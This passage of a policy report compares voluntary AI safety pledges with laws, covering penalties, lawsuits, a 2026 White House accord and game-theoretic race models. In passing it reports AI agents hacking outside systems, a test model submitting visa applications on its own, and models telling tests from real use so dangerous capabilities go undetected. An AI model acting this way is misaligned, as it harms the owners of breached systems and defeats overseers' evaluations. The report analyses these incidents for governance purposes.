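| Framework | Publish one | Write, publish and follow one | Much the same as California | Write and follow one, and give it to the Commission; publish a summary if needed |
| Thresholds | Define intolerable risk | Describe the company's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Much the same as California | Define acceptable risk and justify the definition |
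| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy a model above the thresholds | No general duty, but a company must follow what its framework promises | No general duty | Proceed only if the company judges the risks acceptable |
| Serious incidents | No specific duty to report | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
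| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Mistral signed the EU code but has published no framework. It may have given one to the Commission, since the code does not always require publication.

For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine is $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California. If the company thinks it has a 50% chance of paying the full fine, California's penalty alone deters only breaches worth less than $500,000, while the EU's deters breaches worth up to $300 million. Delaying a major model by a few weeks could easily cost more than California's fine. However, the state can penalise several violations at once, and a lawsuit also brings bad publicity.

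According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments to the state's bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. They also let companies withhold risk assessments of models used internally from the public, as long as the state receives confidential summaries. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that the attorney general enforces these duties, while whistleblowers can sue over retaliation. A customer or campaign group that spots a breach therefore has to persuade the attorney general to act.

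### When a public promise can be used in court

A plaintiff can sometimes sue over a public promise even if no statute mentions it. American federal and state laws forbid companies to deceive customers about things that matter to them. False statements of fact are easier to sue over than broken promises. If a company says outside experts tested a model before its release and none did, the statement is false. If the company promises such tests and later changes its mind, a plaintiff usually has to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or kept advertising it after dropping it.

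Nike's experience shows that statements about good conduct can count as advertising. The campaigner Marc Kasky sued the company in 1998 over its public claims about working conditions at its suppliers' factories. In 2002 California's Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed under state laws on false advertising and unfair competition. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million, so no court decided whether the claims were false.

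Broad wording helps protect a company from claims that its promises were misleading. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after breaching the company's standards of conduct, and shareholders argued that its ethics code had misled them. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because such codes express aspirations rather than facts. On that reasoning, a promise to build "safe" AI would be hard to enforce, unlike a statement that a named test took place before release.

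The 2026 lawsuits against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in show how a case can proceed without relying on a pledge. Duball reports that plaintiffs in a San Francisco class action allege a violation of California's law on computer access and fraud, and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. The state of California sued in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. OpenAI's published promises could still be evidence of the precautions the company considered reasonable. That would help a plaintiff who has already suffered harm, but it would not give anyone the right to make OpenAI run the promised tests beforehand.

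Investors may also bring lawsuits. Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share sale, and its public shareholders can now sue if it misleads them about its safety practices. This should make companies more careful about what they claim. It could also make them promise less, since lawyers trying to reduce the risk of a lawsuit will prefer "we aim to" over "we will".

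### The Joint Commitment and its deadlines

The accord that the White House calls the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Unlike earlier pledges, it gives people the job of checking compliance. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text. President Trump signed the accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not join.

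The September text had no dates. In December the companies agreed some with the government's AI task force, which Stan lists from a White House statement:

| Commitment in the accord | Date agreed in December |
| --- | --- |
| Controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
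| An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the audit |
| An independent board committee to oversee the work and receive the reports | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

These deadlines make some breaches easy to recognise. On 1 January, for example, anyone can ask a company to name its auditor, which they had no basis for asking under the 2023 commitments. LaCasse calls the deadlines "binding" but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

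The audit may be less demanding than it sounds, because the auditor has to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A company with weak controls that work as designed could pass. Companies are due to hire auditors a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. If those standards are mainly procedural, the audits could have as little effect as certification had under Responsible Care.

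The board committee could matter more than it seems, because it makes it harder for directors to claim they didn't know about a risk. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who ignore clear warnings about a central risk. After two crashes of the 737 Max, a Delaware court let shareholders sue Boeing's directors for failing to oversee aircraft safety, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle in 2021. A director of an AI company who read an auditor's warning and did nothing would be in a weaker position than one who never received a report. Such suits are still difficult to win, and they protect shareholders rather than the public.

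The government's own role is growing, though without clear legal powers. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that the task force led by Clayton, the director of national intelligence, includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. After a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, the task force told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour and fix it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

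The task force's leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but they named no penalty. One of them, Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to report breaches and hacks early. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to work out how the government should handle the technology. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

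An earlier arrangement is also voluntary. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to set up a scheme that lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to models with advanced hacking abilities before sharing them with other partners. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government cannot block a release and suggests that companies may take part to win the trust of customers such as banks and federal agencies. If those customers start requiring a government test or a clean audit in their contracts, a company that refuses will lose sales. Ford and other large buyers put similar pressure on suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certificates.

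### The Dumfries House Principles and the Manchester Compact

The Dumfries House Principles have none of these mechanisms. The ten principles were negotiated over two months and include human control, fairness, prudence and human dignity. LaCasse writes that it is unclear whether they are binding. Even if a court treated them as a contract, it would struggle to decide whether a company had been prudent enough or had respected human dignity. They are most likely to be useful as a source of wording for later texts, as the Rio Declaration was.

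In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Outsiders could verify disclosure and independent checks, so the Compact could be more useful than the Dumfries House text if governments agree on details. So far it is only a proposal, and negotiators who need the consent of the United States and China may drop those details, as the Rio negotiators did.

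A government can also cite a non-binding agreement as a reason to legislate later, even before that agreement exists. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. A parliamentary committee had asked for such a bill in September.

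### Do pledges lead to law or replace it?

Officials presented the two White House pledges very differently. In the 2023 statement reproduced by HSToday, the Biden administration announced the commitments together with plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation. The order, issued in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Congress passed no law to back it up, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

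The 2023 commitments were due to lapse once regulation covered the same issues, but the White House text does not specify whether a state law counts. A company could argue that the state law SB 53 has already replaced some of them, even though it is narrower.

In 2026 the administration offered its accord as an alternative to regulation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord's origins also invite suspicion. According to Stan, the idea came from a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, which a federal law would regulate,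 and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who largely controls which bills the House votes on. Zuckerberg then circulated the draft.

Companies have also asked governments to accept pledges in place of rules. In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom proposing that the state treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI argued that this would avoid duplicate requirements, which is a reasonable concern, but the proposal would also have let a company satisfy a state law partly by signing a voluntary text. California did not adopt it in that form.

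Research on other industries explains why this strategy can work. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett start from the fact that campaigning for a law is expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would be worth 10 to the public but cost 3 to get passed. If companies voluntarily do things worth 8, the law would add only 2, so nobody will spend 3 to get it. The public is still better off, with 8 instead of the 7 (10 − 3) it would have gained from the law. But if the companies promise 8 and deliver 2, and the public finds out too late, it has lost 5 by not campaigning.

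The researchers found that American companies cut toxic releases more in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, as one would expect if they were trying to avoid regulation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested whether voluntary action reduces demand for regulation. In survey experiments, they told voters, activists and government officials about modest voluntary environmental programmes. All three groups became less inclined to seek strict regulation, most clearly when every company in the industry had joined. Participants were responding to descriptions, not voting on bills, but the results make it plausible that a prominent accord weakens demand for a law.

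It is harder to show that the 2026 accord has delayed a law. Trump already opposed federal legislation, and Congress was already at an impasse. After the accord, Johnson told reporters that technological change had made an earlier House report on AI legislation obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". That suggests no law was about to pass before the accord. The accord has not ended the debate either. LaCasse reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Bill Gates all published proposals for regulation within a few days of one another, shortly before a new Congress led by Democrats takes office. The stronger criticism is that opponents of a bill can cite the accord when that Congress votes.

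Supporters reply that pledges let governments see which rules work before they impose them. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions unanswered. The signatories themselves accepted in the accord that there might eventually be good reason to make its steps legally binding. SB 53 is the best evidence for this view, because California could copy a kind of document that companies had been writing since 2023. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal framework.

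But when laws did follow pledges, lawmakers usually had their own reasons to pass them. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the first White House pledge, so the pledges influenced some of the EU code's details but not the decision to legislate. Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The voluntary frameworks may have made SB 53 easier to pass, but they may also have made it weaker, since it mostly requires companies to describe their precautions and follow them. The president opposes legislation, and more than three years of pledges have produced no federal safety statute. Congress has also tried to override state AI laws, which would leave companies with fewer binding duties than they have now.

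Governments can learn from a voluntary trial only if they see the results. The accord requires auditors to report to a committee of the company's board, but does not require the company to publish the reports or share them with legislators. The task force could ask for the reports within its 120 days, though the first audits may not be finished by then.

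## How far evidence about declarations applies to AI companies

Researchers have not yet isolated the effect of signing an AI pledge, so predictions about these pledges rely on evidence from governments, chemical plants and banks. How far that evidence applies depends on whether AI companies have similar reasons to keep or break their promises.

### Six features compared

| Feature | Rio Declaration | Earth Charter | AI pledges | Does this help AI pledges to hold? |
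| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of parties | More than 170 governments | Thousands of organisations | Between 6 and 20 companies | Yes |
| Precision | Mostly low | Very low | From very low (Dumfries House) to high (the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework) | Yes, where the text names an act and a date |
| Visibility of a breach | Laws are public; practice is harder to see | Almost none | High for missing documents, low for tests and training inside a company | Only for documents |
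| Gain from a breach | Usually the cost of a regulation | Close to nothing, since the text requires so little | Small for a late document, possibly enormous for a model released early | No, for the promises that matter most |
| Time for norms to spread | 34 years so far | 26 years so far | About three years, with new models every few months | No |
| Who can punish | Other governments, voters and national courts | Nobody in particular | Staff, customers, investors and a few regulators | Somewhat |

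Having few parties helps because each can watch the others, as American nuclear companies did through their institute. Many AI staff also know what their employer has promised, and those with scarce skills can threaten to leave. Journalists pay far more attention to AI companies than they did to corporate climate targets, where they missed nearly every failure. According to Basu, the New York Times revealed on the day of the White House accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report came too late to change that decision, but it should make executives less confident that the next one will stay private.

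Secrecy weakens the companies' pledges because outsiders can't recognise a breach of terms they haven't seen. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others agreed in August 2026 to voluntary government review of their models, under a framework the public could not read.

Even an inspector with full access may misjudge how dangerous a model is. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. Unlike Volkswagen's cheating software, this behaviour may arise without anyone intending it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that this makes the usual remedy, requiring more disclosure, less effective. Rost rates six ways of governing AI and considers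 voluntary company commitments the weakest design, although they are the main mechanism in operation for the most capable models. The ratings are one person's judgement, and Rost offers the patterns in them as hypotheses.

A norm of publishing safety documents can spread quickly among so few companies. The number with a published safety framework rose from three to twelve between May 2024 and December 2025, while Principle 10 of the Rio Declaration took 26 years to become the Escazú Agreement. A norm of stopping development would take longer to form, because companies have to face that decision several times before anyone can tell which choice is normal.

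Rivalry is probably the most important difference between governments and AI companies. A government that ignored the Rio Declaration might save its industries some money, but it seldom took a whole market from a government that complied. An AI company that ignores its safety commitments might take a whole market from a competitor that keeps them.

### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and both have pledged to run a long safety test before each release. If both keep the pledge, each has a 0.5 chance of winning, worth 50. If one firm skips the test while its rival runs it, its chance rises to 0.8, worth 80. Skipping the test also adds a 5% risk of an accident that would cost the firm 200, an expected cost of 10. The firm's expected net gain from breaking the pledge is therefore 20.

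Suppose a firm would gain 20 by breaking its pledge and lose 20 in reputation if others noticed. If the chance of being noticed is 0.8, the expected loss is 16, which is less than the gain, so the firm breaks the pledge. Even if discovery were certain, the expected loss would only equal the gain, and the firm would be indifferent between keeping the pledge and breaking it.

| Payoff to one firm | Rival keeps the pledge | Rival breaks the pledge |
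| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps the pledge | 50 | 20 |
| Breaks the pledge | 80 − 10 − 16 = 54 | 50 − 10 − 16 = 24 |

Each firm does better by breaking the pledge whatever its rival does, so both break it and get 24 instead of the 50 they would get if both kept it. Concern for reputation makes this outcome worse for them but doesn't prevent it.

Now suppose that each firm promises to run the test only as long as the other does, and that an outside inspector tells each what the other is doing. If the rival learns of a breach in time, it skips its own test and the chances return to 0.5 each. The firm that broke the pledge first then gets 24 rather than 54. If *q* is the chance that the rival finds out in time, breaking the pledge is worth:

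54 − 30*q*

This is less than 50 once *q* exceeds about 0.13. Even if the breach did not harm the firm's reputation, a *q* above two thirds would be enough. The inspector is useful mainly because the rival can respond, and much less because the public might disapprove.

The arrangement needs both an inspector and a condition that releases a company from its commitment if a rival breaks the same commitment. Without an inspector, the company would find out too late that the rival had broken its word, and without the condition, it would have to go on testing while it lost to that rival. OpenAI's clause about competitors includes the condition but no inspector.

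A conditional promise can also fail. If each firm expects the other to skip the test, both will skip it, because 24 is more than 20. A false alarm could start the same process. Carrying out the threat is also dangerous, because two firms then release untested models instead of one.

### When safety commitments spread

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies a similar race with an evolutionary model, in which developers tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. Two developers compete over many rounds. Working safely costs money and moves a developer forward at speed 1, while working unsafely is free and faster, at speed 1.5 in the main example. The first to finish wins a large prize. An unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything, and the risk grows with the number of rounds it worked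 unsafely.

The need for a pledge depends on that risk. For an unsafe speed *s*, Han and colleagues calculate two limits:

lower limit = 1 − 1/*s*

upper limit = 1 − 1/(3*s*)

At a speed of 1.5, the two limits on the risk of disaster are about 33% and 78%. When the risk is below 33%, unsafe work is better for developers both individually and as a group. Above 78%, developers work safely without any agreement. Between the two limits, they would be better off if everyone worked safely, but unsafe work tends to spread.

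Before a race, the two developers can agree to work safely, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept it. Han and colleagues included five strategies. A developer can commit and keep its word, commit and cheat, refuse to commit but work safely, or refuse to commit and work unsafely. Under the fifth strategy, a developer commits, works safely only with a partner who has also committed, and punishes a partner who cheats.

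This fifth strategy dominates in the lower part of the middle range, where commitments do the most good. At low risk, most developers openly refuse to commit, and at high risk, most work safely without committing. Han and colleagues see this as an advantage over punishing all unsafe work, which would also discourage risks they consider worth taking.

The result depends on sanctions. When a developer is punished for breaking its commitment, its speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, and the developer that punishes it also loses some speed. If both lose the same amount of speed, some developers that commit and then cheat survive. An outside institution can punish cheats instead, with similar results, though a penalty half as large works less well between the two limits.

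Developers in the model can choose whether to accept a commitment, but once accepted it resembles a contract with a severe penalty. The model therefore only weakly supports the AI pledges as they stand, because no AI company can cut a rival's speed by two thirds for breaking the Seoul commitments. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a cheat's public reputation might serve as the penalty instead, but in the two-firm race above that damage was too small. In the model, a disaster also hurts only the developer that took the risk. If the public shared the loss, unsafe work could be harmful even where it is desirable in the model.

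### Models from 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked under what conditions two firms interested only in profit would slow development without government intervention.

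In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, where 1 is the fastest that a firm can develop its AI. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster can happen that ends both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. What the firms do depends on how dangerous it is to race:

| Danger from racing | Result |
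| --- | --- |
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | The firms race, and lasting joint restraint is impossible |
| Between the two limits | Racing and restraint are both stable |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Restraint is stable, and unconditional racing is not |

Fudenberg and Koh use *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1 in one example, which gives limits of 0.5 and 1. Between these limits, both firms would earn more if both held back, but each races if it expects the other to race. Both can keep holding back if each promises to do so until the other breaks the agreement, and to race forever after that. Faster safety research lowers both limits, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

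This result is more hopeful than the history of voluntary programmes, because the danger to the firms themselves provides some of the restraint that a regulator would otherwise have to impose. But both firms in the model know how high the danger is, whereas AI executives disagree about it, and one who thinks it is low has no reason to hold back.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where firms can hide new models until they deploy them. In the middle range, firms keep holding back only if the delay before deployment is short enough, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a larger lead before its rival can react. A pledge to report internal models promptly could therefore do more to sustain restraint than a pledge to publish a report on release.

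Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic. The paper models three companies that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, starting from AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ending with AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. If the companies race, this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that served their joint interest, it would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to 6%.

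A company accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the total danger by at least:

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of companies and *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits (0.25%). The last part measures competition, where κ is the advantage of a month's lead (0.075) and π is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake (0.5). The first term is 0.75% rather than 0.25% because each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. Competition adds 7.5%, bringing the total to about 8.3%. Under the common rule the figure is 0.25%, so racing companies reject many delays that would benefit them jointly.

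In the model, companies spend a larger share of their computing power on this research when there are more of them. Two companies spend 11%, three spend 50%, and four spend 95%, the most the model allows. Six signatories may therefore be too many to stop racing, even if they may be few enough to monitor each other.

If one of the three companies slows down alone, the others slow only a little, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. A voluntary pledge on speed would not hold in the model, because each company would gain by speeding up again. Gan notes that the White House accord doesn't mention speed. If the accord's audits led companies to raise the share of their computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, they would also race faster, and the chance of catastrophe would still be about 54%.

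These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that racing companies would use 50% of their computing power for capability research. The common rule would also nearly halt that research, cutting it to 0.06% of computing power. A milder rule that delayed the companies by at most a year would reduce the risk only to 47%.

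The two models give different results for voluntary restraint largely because companies in Gan's model choose their level of research only once, so they can't speed up if another company breaks its pledge. That rules out the conditional promise that works in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each company holds back only as long as the others do. Real companies can respond to a breach if they find out in time. The strongest argument for voluntary pledges therefore depends on monitoring that current pledges mostly lack.

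Trailing companies may be the first to break a conditional pledge, under which one signatory's breach releases all the others. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that falling behind led players to develop unsafely. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) sets out the rules of the two-company race, in which the leader at the end wins 100. Unsafe work always earns more within a round, but the harm comes later, through accumulated risk. If real companies behave like the players, a conditional pledge is most fragile when one signatory drops behind.

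### Lessons from other soft law

Gary Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez are among the main supporters of using soft law for AI. They argue that legislatures are slow and guidelines are easier to revise. With Lucille Tournas, they looked for lessons in earlier uses of soft law (*Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance*, 2020). But in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Marchant calls soft law a "second-best approach" and expects it to work better when others enforce it indirectly. For example, an insurer could refuse to cover a company that ignores a safety standard.

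Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* reports that, of 634 soft-law programmes for AI, about two thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. The more effective approaches had credible indirect enforcement and a reputation for legitimacy. For example, stem cell research guidelines are not law, but many funders and journals expect scientists to follow them.

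This comparison is less encouraging for the largest AI companies. A scientist who loses a grant may have to stop work, whereas Anthropic raised a record sum from investors after dropping its promise to pause. Gutierrez told Tech Monitor that if organisations do not find it in their interest to enforce a programme, "it will certainly be abandoned". The case reports so far mostly support his view.

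The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, rejects the hope that AI declarations will become law as earlier ones did. Floridi, who once advised several of the technology industry's self-regulation schemes, accepts that some soft law prepares the way for binding rules, but he thinks most international AI declarations replace such rules. Signing is easy and refusing looks bad, so companies and governments sign and change little. Each declaration without consequences then makes the next one less credible.

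He gives two reasons why AI differs from nuclear technology, which came under binding international controls over decades. AI changes within months, so institutions have less time to catch up, and the most powerful parties benefit from keeping its governance fragmented. The same reasons make environmental soft law a doubtful guide to AI, since the Rio principles had decades to reach courts and treaties.

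Floridi proposes four signs that a declaration is leading towards law: a review or expiry date, a timetable for a binding text, specific duties for named parties, and monitoring or reporting. He considers all four necessary but not sufficient. The White House accord has duties for named companies and some monitoring. It fails his test because it mentions later legislation without a timetable.

The test may be too strict. Floridi also classes the 2024 Seoul statement as a substitute for law, yet less than two years later California turned one of the companies' Seoul promises into a legal requirement. He could fairly reply that only one state did this, and that its law left out the promise to stop.
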